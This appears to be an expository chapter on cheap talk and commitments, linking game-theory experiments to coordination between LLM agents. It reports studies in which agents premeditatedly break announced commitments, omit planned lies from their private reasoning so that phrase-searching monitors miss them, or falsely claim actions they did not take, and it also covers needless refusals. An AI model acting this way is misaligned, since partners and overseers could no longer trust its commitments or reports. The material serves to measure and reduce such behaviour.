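Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, found a setting in which Aumann's conclusion can be proved. Two firms each decide whether to upgrade their software, which brings each firm 100 if both upgrade and nothing if only one does. Firm 2's upgrade costs 90. Firm 1's costs 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and at 110 firm 1 will never upgrade. Without messages, firm 2 expects to gain at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from upgrading, so neither firm upgrades.

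Now suppose firm 1 can announce its cost. If each firm's upgrade also causes the other a small loss of 1, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 to keep the old software, so it truthfully reports a high cost. Firm 2 can therefore believe firm 1 when it reports a low cost, and both upgrade. If each upgrade instead brings the other firm a small benefit of 1, a high-cost firm 1 will claim to have a low cost. Firm 2 can no longer believe that claim, so neither firm upgrades, even though upgrading together would be worth slightly more to both than in the first case.

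Baliga and Morris prove that messages can't convey any information if the receiver has only two actions and every kind of sender prefers the same one. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) has a similar proof for a model of conflict in which all senders want the receiver to cooperate. In that model, even a very small cost of sending a message can make messages partly informative if the cost differs between senders.

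When interests conflict only partly, a vague announcement can be believable even when an exact one is not. Farrell and Rabin explain this with a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which also applies to estimates of how long a task will take. Suppose that A's task will take anything from 0 to 10 hours, all equally likely, and that A wants B to expect it to take one hour less than A does. B cannot trust an exact figure, because A would understate the time by an hour, and by more if B corrected for that. But A can honestly say whether the task will take more or less than 7 hours. If A says "less", B expects 3.5 hours on average, and if A says "more", 8.5. If A needs 8 hours, it wants B to expect 7, and 8.5 is closer to that than 3.5, so A has no reason to say "less".

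### What people do in stag hunts

Charness's experiment in Barcelona directly tested Aumann's argument. In each of ten rounds, participants had a new anonymous partner, and one of the two marked on a slip of paper which action they intended to play but remained free to play either. Senders announced stag 95% of the time. After a stag announcement, both players hunted stag in 282 of 315 cases (89.5%). Without messages, only 16% of pairs did so.

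Senders who announced stag played it 94% of the time, which is above all three thresholds, so receivers were right to trust them. The margin was thin in the third game, where senders followed through on 79 of 89 announcements, or 88.8%, and the threshold was 87.5%.

Charness tested whether people simply dislike breaking a written promise by having another group use the same slips of paper in a prisoner's dilemma, where the sender gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept the promise only 7 times, and receivers cooperated in response only 6 times.

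Charness also used the second game to test Farrell's point about the order of decisions. Senders now chose their action before marking the slip, and everyone knew this. They still announced stag 82% of the time, but only 57% of those announcements were true, far below the 86% that receivers needed. Of the six groups, two hunted stag almost always, two soon gave it up and two stayed mixed. The results differed significantly from those with the normal order but not from those without messages, though six groups is a small sample. An agent that announces an edit it has already made is in a similar position to these senders, though its partner may be able to look at the edit.

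Announcements have helped less in other experiments. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players announced their intentions at the same time. One of the games had the structure and the 7/8 threshold of Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt. Both players announced the better action 130 times, but both then played it in only 32 of those cases (25%). Messages raised the share of mismatched outcomes from 27% to 47%, because some players trusted announcements that others did not mean.

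Clark and colleagues also used a game from *Communication in coordination games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), in which the safe action pays 800 whatever the other player does. A sender who plans to play safe therefore gains nothing by lying, so Aumann's argument does not apply. In this game, players who agreed on the better outcome reached it 137 times out of 148.

The number of people who talk seems to explain part of the disagreement. When Charness repeated the less successful game of Clark and colleagues with only one player sending a message, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, compared both arrangements on 136 people recruited online and also found that one message worked better than two. The table shows how often pairs reached the better outcome:

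| Experiment | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, safe action pays a fixed amount | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same game | 2% | | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, stag hunt | 5.5% | | 18.5% |
| Charness, three stag hunts | 16% | 86% | |
| Agranov, stag hunt | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

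The figures from Cooper and colleagues suggest the opposite, but in their game a sender had less reason to announce the risky action. When Charness repeated it with one sender, 72% of pairs reached the better outcome, and in most of the rest the sender had announced the safe action. In Agranov's last game, the better outcome raised the players' combined payoff by as much as in the ordinary stag hunt, but one player got all of the gain. When only one player could send a message, fewer than half of senders proposed that outcome. Receivers mostly went along with the sender's announcement, so pairs missed the better outcome more because senders didn't propose it than because receivers didn't trust them.

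Even when announcements are believable, players may not propose the action that is better for both. Clark and colleagues tested a third game, whose announcements pass both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements were for the better action, and most pairs settled on the worse equilibrium. The worse equilibrium paid each player 900 and the better one paid 1,000, so players may have thought the extra 100 was not worth the risk.

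Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* offers an explanation of why stag announcements work on people. In its model, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. The least sophisticated receivers take announcements at face value. A sender who thinks one step further expects the receiver to believe a stag announcement, and so announces stag and plays it. The model assumes that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying, and without that assumption messages have no effect. It also predicts that two messages usually do better than one in the stag hunt, but Agranov's results contradict this.

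Language models are trained on human writing and may have picked up people's slight preference for honesty. A builder can test how often a particular model does what it announced and compare that rate with the threshold for the game.

### Promises between agents that meet again

The experiments kept giving participants new partners so that nobody could build a reputation. Agents that work together repeatedly have more reason to keep their promises. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Aumann describes how the theory of repeated games can explain cooperation and trust among players who care only about their own payoffs.

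Suppose that Susan and Roberto play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, and that after each round there is a probability *d* that they will play another. They agree to work hard until one of them slacks, and to put in low effort ever after. Farrell and Rabin describe such an agreement, known as a trigger strategy, between two firms that want to keep prices high. If Susan keeps her promise, she gets 7 in every round, which adds up to 7/(1 − *d*) on average. If she breaks it, she gets 8 once and 6 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good when

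7/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 1/2.

So a promise that was worthless in a single round becomes self-committing if the chance of another round is at least one half.

This calculation assumes that Roberto always notices when Susan slacks. If he notices only with probability *m*, then *d*, the chance of another round, has to be at least 1/(1 + *m*), which is two thirds when *m* = 1/2. The players must also be unsure which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to work hard in a round they know is final. The promise would then lose its value in the round before, and so on back to the first. An agent that a developer starts for one task and then deletes has no next round, so it lacks this incentive unless others hold its conduct against the developer or against later agents running the same model.

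Repetition does not automatically make the promise self-signalling. If Susan secretly plans to slack from the first day, she still wants Roberto to believe her, because she gets 8 in the first round instead of 6 and is no worse off later. Farrell and Rabin note that a harsher punishment can change this. Suppose Roberto stops working with anyone who breaks a promise, and Susan gets nothing without him. She then gets 8 in total if he believes her false promise, and 6/(1 − *d*) if he never believes her. If *d* is above one quarter, she would rather he did not believe a false promise, so he can trust the promise she makes. But Roberto needs someone else to work with, or the punishment will hurt him as much as it hurts her.

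## Testing whether agents do what they announce

Knowing what an agent would gain by breaking an announcement is not enough to predict whether it will, because language models do not always choose the action with the highest payoff, and two models facing the same payoffs can behave very differently. A builder therefore has to measure how often a particular model does what it announces, rather than rely on what the model says about its own commitment. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model said beforehand that it was strongly committed to its rules, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model.

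### A test in three stages

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play simple games in three stages. First, each agent writes a private plan stating which action it intends to take and what it will tell the others. The agents then announce their actions one after another, each seeing the announcements made before its own. Finally, each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its real action. Agents face no penalty for acting differently from what they announced. After each round, they see what everyone did and give each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which they see when planning the next round.

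Comparing the stages gives two measures. The break rate is the share of announcements that the agent did not carry out. The premeditation rate is the share of those broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan. Suppose that agent A looks after five functions and tells agent B that each of them will return `None` for a missing record:

| Function | Private plan | Announcement | Action | Result |
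|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_user` | `None` | `None` | `None` | kept |
| `load_order` | error | `None` | error | broken as planned |
| `load_invoice` | `None` | `None` | error | broken on impulse |
| `load_address` | error | `None` | `None` | kept after all |
| `load_cart` | error | `None` | error | broken as planned |

Agent A broke three of its five announcements, so its break rate is 60%. Two of the three breaks were planned, so its premeditation rate is 67%. Planned breaks suggest a problem with the agent's incentives or instructions, while an agent that changes its plan late may only need a chance to send a correction.

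In a game with more than two actions, an agent can also do something it neither planned nor announced. Shi and colleagues' formula counts this as premeditated if the plan and the announcement differed, but they write that it should not count.

### What three models did

The experiment covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 conditions. In 18 of them, five copies of one model played one of six games. In the other 108, one or two agents ran a different model from the rest. Each condition had 20 runs of ten rounds. The table gives the break rates in the single-model groups, with the premeditation rate in brackets:

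| Game | Rules for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays 10 if at most two go, otherwise −5; staying home pays 0 | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch up to five fish each; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
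| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0 and the others 1; if nobody volunteers, all get −5 | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Put up to five tokens into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; receive three times the lowest effort minus twice your own | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The share of announcements that agents broke ranged from 10% to 99% for Llama, 15% to 97% for GPT and 0% to 62% for Claude. Over all 18 groups, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and 79% of those breaks were already in the agent's private plan. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where agents usually planned to do what they announced but changed their decisions after hearing the others.

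Some models broke fewer of their announcements as they played more rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. They kept ordering the expensive dish throughout but stopped promising to order the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude agents both began by breaking almost every announcement and were breaking fewer than 10% by the last round. Their payoffs show that by then GPT agents were contributing almost nothing, while Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens on average.

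GPT agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and their break rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% to about 33%. A one-round test would have overstated GPT's reliability in the Volunteer's Dilemma and greatly understated Claude's in the Diner's Dilemma.

The prompts probably raised these figures. They described a strategic game, told each agent to maximise its own outcome, and asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests to the agent that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

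### When a broken announcement does harm

The high break rate of the Llama groups in the Diner's Dilemma did no damage. The agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 per round, compared with the 2.00 they would have earned by doing as they said. A partner that knew this habit could have predicted their orders by assuming the opposite of every announcement, since there are only two dishes.

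In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements and Claude agents 60%. Nobody volunteered in any of the 20 runs with either model, so every agent lost 5. An agent that hears someone else offer to volunteer can reasonably decide its own help is unnecessary, but if all five reason this way, nobody volunteers. Coding agents could fail the same way if each announces that it will run the tests and then leaves them to the others.

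In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study by the same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort broken announcements by who gains and who loses. They gave nine models a single round of the same six games, told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its action. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

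The classification assumes that everyone else does as announced. Suppose three agents play Weakest Link and announce efforts of 5, 4 and 2. If the first agent does as it announced, it receives 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. If it lowers its effort to 2, it receives 2, and the others lose nothing because the lowest effort is still 2, so this is a "win-win" break. A selfish break helps the agent at the group's expense, an altruistic break helps the group at the agent's expense, and a sabotaging break helps neither. The models took available win-win breaks 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish breaks.

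The average of 56.6% therefore includes many breaks that were sensible and harmless. The researchers also assigned the announcements, covering every possible combination, so the models often had to decide whether to honour announcements they might never have chosen to make. A low break rate is not always good either. Qwen3-30B kept its word most often, but in 81% of the three-player Weakest Link scenarios it passed up a change that would have helped it and hurt nobody.

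When agent A breaks an announcement, the harm to agent B depends on what B has built on it. If A announces that `load_user` will return `None` and log the failed lookup, A can drop the logging without affecting the login page. A break rate that counts dropped logging the same as a changed return value will not show B which announcements it can rely on.

### Groups that mix models

Llama did badly in the Diner's Dilemma when its partners ran other models. One Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while they earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37 each. When it announced last and could see everyone else's announcements, it did slightly worse among Claude agents and much worse among GPT agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

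Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as binding and adjusting its own choice to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. A model that treats announcements as binding will lose to models that don't whenever they promise to cooperate and then do not.

The detailed results only partly support this explanation. The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.20 more, because the other four pay the rest of the extra cost. If all five order it, each earns 2. If one diner orders the cheap dish and the other four order the expensive one, that diner earns −1.80 and the others earn 3.20 each. The payoffs of 0.02 and 2.62 would result if the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time.

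But the Claude agents broke their announcements only 14% of the time in that condition, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish truthfully. The GPT agents broke theirs 79% of the time, yet Llama lost less to them. So false promises cannot be the main reason for Llama's losses to Claude. A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it does among its own copies. If so, warning it about dishonest partners might not help much.

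In the reverse arrangement, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99 per round, while the Llama agents earned 1.95. GPT and Claude agents playing together earned 2 each because they all ordered the expensive dish.

One agent can earn much more than another without exploiting it. Shi and colleagues describe the payoff gaps in the El Farol game as small, but their full results include a Claude agent that earned 7.40 among four Llama agents earning 0.04. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, so Claude could go to an uncrowded bar without reducing their payoffs. Comparing the lower-earning agent's payoff with what it earns among copies of itself can help a builder tell whether it was exploited.

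### What a private plan can show

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not show how a model reaches its decision. The agent also sees its plan again before it announces and before it acts, so some of the agreement between plan and action may come from the agent following text in its own prompt. This would raise the premeditation rate.

Models can also break an announcement with no mention of it in their reasoning. In the one-shot study, Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no awareness that the chosen action differed from the announced one. A monitor could catch these cases by comparing the announcement with the action, but would miss them if it only searched for phrases such as "break my promise".

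*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, as it plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed only to maximise their payoff broke 1.1%. The researchers then tested whether classifiers could distinguish the promises that deceptive agents planned to break from those they meant to keep. A classifier using the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance, while one using the model's internal activations separated the two perfectly.

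This is good evidence that private reasoning can omit a planned lie, but weaker evidence that activations can reveal one in advance. The agent meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the comparison. The classifier also read the activations when the agent stated its action, so it may have detected the choice rather than an earlier plan to deceive. Builders can read activations only in models they run on their own machines, which rules out most commercial models.

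In the same experiment, a program reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10%, so an agent could defect by accident after deciding to cooperate. Real agents have similar accidents when a tool call fails or a merge drops an edit. Logging the attempted action as well as the result lets a builder tell whether an agent broke its commitment deliberately.

Newer models also differ in how well their words match their actions. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two copies of a model were told how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, could each apologise, and then chose their next moves. Mistral apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when the partner cooperated. When one agent had defected and an apology came with compensation, GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs then cooperated,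 but Claude and Mistral pairs did not. An apology does not announce a specific action, so these results don't measure how often agents break commitments, but they are a reason not to infer one model's conduct from another's.

### Promises that cannot be kept

An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" but will not run again until the user writes. The promise fails as soon as the chatbot makes it, regardless of the chatbot's incentives or honesty.

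Their feasibility rule asks whether the agent's tools and runtime give it any way to carry out the promised action at the promised time. If not, the commitment is empty, for one or more of three reasons:

- In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises to send an email without access to email.
- In a temporal failure, the action falls at a time when the agent will not be running and it has no way to schedule it.
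- In an agentive failure, somebody else would have to act and the agent cannot assign them the job.

A program can apply this rule to a single reply, without waiting to see what happens. Even when a promise is feasible, the agent must act on it. An agent with a reminder tool must call it in the same turn, or its promise is as useless as it would be without the tool.

Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about their runtime, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these replies contained an empty promise, and the rest claimed that the agent had already done something it had not. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was only 4.4%, mostly because it said that it could not do what the user asked. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and ran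 with different settings. The judging system also flagged some replies that human reviewers would have cleared, but the open models' failure rate is still at least 31.5% when all of these are removed.

The researchers tried three fixes on the open models and counted needless refusals, where a model declined something it could have done. The changes are in percentage points:

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
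|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the runtime in the prompt | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct the model to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, no refusal is needless, because the model can't do any of the requested tasks. Once it has a scheduler, the instructions make it decline reminders it could have set. Checking and rewriting replies works better, but it requires an extra pass over each one, and it increased needless refusals by 5 points when the tool was a memory store. It also corrects only what the agent says. A model that promised a reminder without setting one will now admit this, but the user still gets no reminder.

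These were all promises to users, so the rates may not carry over to messages between agents, but the rule does. If A tells B "I'll let you know if the return value changes" and then finishes its session, A can keep the promise only if the harness starts it again. The harness can check this when A sends the message, since it has A's tool list and schedule.

### A test plan for a mixed team

Suppose that a team will use one model to write shared functions and another to write the pages that call them. A builder could test it as follows:

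1. Check every kind of announcement for feasibility first. Otherwise promises that an agent cannot keep will count as broken and look like dishonesty.
2. Use the model versions, prompts, harness and kinds of task that the real team will use. Run each model in both roles, with the other model and with its own copies, and vary at random which agent speaks first.
3. Record each announcement in a fixed form and have a program compare it with the merged code. Calculate a separate rate for each kind of announcement, since an agent may be reliable about return values and unreliable about deadlines.
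4. Record whether the receiver used the announcement and what each break cost it. The CooperBench failures included partners that ignored accurate messages, which a break rate cannot detect.
5. Repeat some runs without messages to see whether announcements help at all. In others, have a third agent tell the sender to drop its promise, since *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models do so on anyone's word.

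The builder can then compare each rate with *L*/(*G* + *L*), the probability above which the receiver should rely on an announcement. The closer the sender's true rate is to this threshold, the more runs the test needs. In the stag hunt, the sender must follow through at least 7/8 of the time. If it follows through in all of 23 independent runs, it probably meets the threshold, because a sender with a true rate of 7/8 would have a perfect record less than 5% of the time (0.875²³ ≈ 0.046). But a sender that follows through 95% of the time would have a perfect record in only 31% of such tests. With 100 runs, the builder can allow up to six failures to follow through at the same level of confidence, and the 95% sender will pass 77% of the time.

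About 100 runs for each pairing and kind of task is therefore a reasonable starting point when mistakes are serious. For `load_user` with a shared score, where the threshold is one third, three runs would meet the same standard if the agent kept its announcement in all three. Among published experiments, Shi and colleagues used 20 runs per condition, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) used 30, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used 100. If the true rate is near 50% and the runs are independent, the margins of error are about 22, 18 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

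Ten rounds in one run cannot replace ten runs, because each round affects the next. An agent that catches its partner lying in round one may retaliate in round two, and its partner then responds to that. The agents in a group also read the same announcements, so their choices in a round are related. In an extreme case, Lorè and colleagues found that 91.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B agents playing without messages changed their action after every round, so those agents' first action was enough to predict the other nine.

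If any two rounds of a run have correlation *r*, then *m* rounds give as much information about the average as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent rounds. With *r* = 0.5, ten rounds give only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. This matters for the Claude groups in Weakest Link, which kept all 1,000 announcements. If these were independent, the true break rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%. But they came from only 20 runs, and 20 runs without a break are still compatible with a break somewhere in up to 14% of runs.

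The builder should therefore treat each run as a unit when calculating a margin of error. Lorè and colleagues did this by randomly drawing whole pairs of agents from their results, allowing repeats, until they had a new sample of the original size. They recalculated the result for 10,000 such samples and took the range that contained the middle 95%.

Simple games are cheap to run. The 2,520 runs by Shi and colleagues cost an estimated $1,685, or about 67 cents each. Coding tasks can cost much more, so a builder may have to start by testing the pairings and announcements that the team will rely on most. The builder also needs to retest when the sending or receiving model changes to a new version, because the old rates were measured with the previous one.

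## Writing the plan and getting it agreed

An agent can keep or break an announced commitment only if the commitment is specific. If A tells B "I'm improving how we handle missing users", A will have kept its word whether `load_user` returns `None`, returns an empty record or raises a clearer error. B cannot use that message to write the login page, and no program can check the merged code against it.

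### What a usable plan contains

The table compares a vague version of A's plan with one that B could work from. The test `test_missing_user` looks up an unknown name and checks that the result is `None`.

| Part of the plan | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "We" | A |
| On what | User lookup | `load_user(name)` in `accounts.py` |
| With what result | Missing users work better | Returns `None` for an unknown name instead of raising `UserNotFound`; the function's name, its argument and its result for known users stay the same |
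| In which order | Not stated | A merges first, then B merges the login page |
| By when | "Soon" | Within A's next 30 steps |
| What it depends on | Not stated | Nothing from B |
| What the partner should do | "Bear this in mind" | Check for `None` before calling `check_password`; object now if the page needs a different result |
| What remains open | Not stated | Whether failed lookups go into the log, which does not affect the page |

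When agent A shares a plan with agent B, the intended result, including what will stay the same, matters more to B than line numbers do, although line numbers were associated with fewer merge conflicts on CooperBench. Listing what is still undecided, as agents do under *Claim Plane*, keeps B from relying on a decision that A hasn't made.

The deadline is in steps because language models are poor at tracking time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes pairs of models that negotiated against a clock. GPT-5.1 pairs that knew only the total time reached a deal in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% for pairs that saw the time remaining at the start of every turn. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the models reached a deal in more than 95% of negotiations. So a plan should set deadlines that the harness can count or observe,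 such as a number of steps or a merge.

A can easily leave out the request to its partner, because it may think its plan is only about its own work. Khatua and colleagues found that the few pairs that negotiated well on CooperBench made very complete requests. One agent offered mutually exclusive options and specified what both agents would do under each, so its partner only had to choose.

### The plan as two commitments

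Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). As *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) explains the notation, the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. If the condition is simply "true", the debtor owes the result unconditionally. The vague plan then becomes:

- C(A, B, true, missing users work better)

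The usable plan becomes two commitments, because it asks something of B as well:

- C(A, B, true, `test_missing_user` passes on the main branch within 30 steps)
- C(B, A, `test_missing_user` passes on the main branch, the login page checks for `None` and merges after A's change)

B owes nothing under the second commitment until it accepts A's request.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, requires that anyone can judge objectively whether the debtor has delivered the result. He distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, "`load_user` returns `None`" differs from "B believes that `load_user` returns `None`", and only the first keeps the login page from crashing. The test lets anyone check the result objectively. Singh's version of the formula also names the group whose rules apply and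 which settles disputes between debtor and creditor. For coding agents, this could be the project whose maintainers decide what gets merged.

The words "after A's change" are needed even though the condition already mentions that change. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a condition imposes no order in time, so a debtor may bring about the result before the condition holds. Without those words, B could merge the page early, let it crash on the old error for a day, and still satisfy the formula. Writing the order into the result also makes clear that B is responsible for keeping that order.

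The same paper advises an agent to check that it has enough control to keep a commitment before making it. That control can come from its own actions or from what others have committed to do for it. B can safely promise a page that works with `None` only because A has committed to returning `None`.

### How GenCoord forms a commitment

In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a protocol around this pair of commitments and tested it in the video game Minecraft. In one task, two agents, A and B, have to put a crafting table in a chest. A knows what the order is for, and B knows which of them has to craft it. A should hand over wooden planks if B is crafting, or the finished table if A is.

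Suppose that B has to craft. The agents then go through these steps:

1. A's model writes a proposal of two lines. The first lists A's own steps, and the second lists what A asks B to do afterwards. In the protocol's short language, it could look like this:

```
SELF resource.obtain(item=oak_planks,q=4) > resource.deliver(item=oak_planks,q=4,to=agent_b)
REQ agent_b craft.item(item=crafting_table,q=1,input=oak_planks) > resource.deliver(item=crafting_table,q=1,dst=order_chest)
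```

2. A program checks that the proposal is well formed. For example, every skill must exist, every quantity must be a positive whole number, and the request must name the right partner.
3. B turns the request into a plan for itself. B's model can write this plan, or a program can build it directly from the request without calling a model.
4. A second set of rules compares the two sides. B's steps must match the ones A requested, apart from differences in spelling. Both sides must agree on who hands what to whom, how much of it and where. The combined order must also contain no loop, such as A waiting for B's table while B waits for A's planks.
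5. If everything fits, a commitment forms and the agents start work. If anything does not fit, neither agent owes the other anything.

Let *H* stand for "B has received the planks" and *T* for "the table is in the chest". The agents now have two commitments:

- C(A, B, true, *H*)
- C(B, A, *H*, *T*)

If agent A agrees to deliver planks and agent B agrees to make a table from them, A is committed from the start, but B is committed only once it has the planks. If B's commitment were unconditional, B would be in breach whenever A failed to deliver, even though B can't make the table without planks. Making B's commitment conditional on receiving them means that a failure is attributed to the agent that caused it.

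B's duty activates only after the software has verified A's claim of delivery by reading both inventories from the game. The software also records the transfer as an event, because crafting uses up the planks and their absence from B's inventory would later wrongly suggest that A had never delivered them.

For the login page, the equivalent of receipt is `test_missing_user` passing on the main branch. B can draft the page earlier but does not have to merge it until the test passes. A check like this would have revealed that the CooperBench agent had only half made the constructor change it reported.

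These rules check that the two halves of a plan fit together, but not that the plan is the right one. Zhu and colleagues showed this by replacing B's correct reply with one that gave the crafting to the wrong agent. In 480 trials, pairs running a DeepSeek model formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but never completed the task as assigned. Somebody therefore also has to check the plan against the original task.

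### Shorter messages and longer plans

Zhu and colleagues compared their short language with two alternatives. One was JSON, a common data format, with the same fields and the same number of model calls. The other was free-form conversation that ended in a structured agreement. They trained a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to use each format, and all three versions completed every task in the comparison. The agents differed in how long they took to reach a commitment:

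| Format | Tokens generated | Bytes sent to partner | Median time to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short language | 79 | 76 | 2.27 s |
| JSON | 268 | 303 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form | 266 | 1,061 | 7.13 s |

The short language cut the median time by 68.2% compared with free-form messages. JSON was just as structured, and its messages were less than a third as long in bytes as the free-form ones, but it saved almost no time because its long field names, such as `requested_plan` and `depends_on`, made the model generate as many tokens as a conversation did. For this small model, the delay depended mainly on how many tokens it had to generate.

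Saving about five seconds is worthwhile for agents that coordinate constantly. But most of each Minecraft episode was spent carrying out the work, so the median episode was only 17.4% shorter. With a larger DeepSeek model running on a remote service, the short language reduced the average time to commitment by 30.4%. The difference would hardly matter for coding agents that work for minutes or hours. For them, the reason to use a fixed format is that a program can check it, and JSON is as good as the short language for that.

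A plan can also cover more than one step. An agent in the single-step version had to make a new decision after fetching its material, whereas in the multistep version it committed to the whole sequence at once. On four types of task absent from the training data, the success rate rose from 91.3% to 98.1% with multistep plans, and the average number of decisions fell from 2.91 to 1.98.

Making fewer decisions probably explains only part of this gain. If every decision were equally likely to go wrong, the reduction would raise success from 91.3% to about 94%. The rest may come from training, since the two versions learned from different examples, although the single-step model had more of them. The worlds were also static, so nothing forced an agent to abandon a long plan halfway. Zhu and colleagues note that they did not measure the drawbacks of such revisions.

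The sender can also state just a goal and its constraints, leaving the receiver to work out the steps. In another test, goals took 662 bytes to send and acknowledge, compared with 741 for full paths, but the receiver needed about 2 milliseconds to find a solution instead of 0.065. In 100 cases, the receiver found a different path from the sender's, and it completed the task every time.

Writing a complete plan can be harder for a model than carrying one out. When the small model wrote plans from a kind of task description it had not trained on, 43.1% of its 1,152 attempts produced a complete plan. When a program supplied complete plans, receivers carried them out without a failure.

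### Who announces first

The simplest way for two agents to agree on a plan is for one to announce its plan and the other to adapt. This takes the fewest messages and prevents conflicting announcements. The agent whose decision the other depends on should usually go first. For example, if A is writing `load_user` and B is writing a page that uses it, A should go first, because B needs to know what the function returns, while A can write it without knowing what the page looks like.

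However, the first agent, A, has to plan without the information the other agents have. B may have found that a password-reset page imports `UserNotFound`, so deleting that error class would break the page. B therefore needs a chance to object before A's plan becomes final.

If all agents announce their plans at once, none of them has to wait, but they need another round and a rule about who gives way if the plans clash. When Mediratta and colleagues told agents to reconcile their changes, they also required the agents to exchange plans before writing any code and to confirm their assumptions before finishing.

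Counter-proposals let the second agent correct the first. In GenCoord, agent B can accept agent A's request, reject it or propose one alternative. If A asks B to craft the table but the task assigns that job to A, B's counteroffer keeps the goal and changes only who crafts and what A hands over. A's model then rewrites the plan for both agents. When a DeepSeek model wrote both the first proposal and the revision, it completed 414 of 480 tasks (86.3%). B's replies came from a fixed program, so the test did not measure how well a model would choose a counteroffer.

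Free-form bargaining derails more easily. In an example from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a buyer offers a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replies by offering accessories and asking for a $5,000 allowance, without mentioning the down payment. Each offer is sensible by itself, but the second does not build on the first. Having the models plan a trade before each offer brought no clear improvement.

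A counter-proposal should therefore list which terms it accepts and which it replaces. B could reply, "I accept `None` and the merge order. Please keep the `UserNotFound` class, because the password-reset page imports it." A then has one point left to decide.

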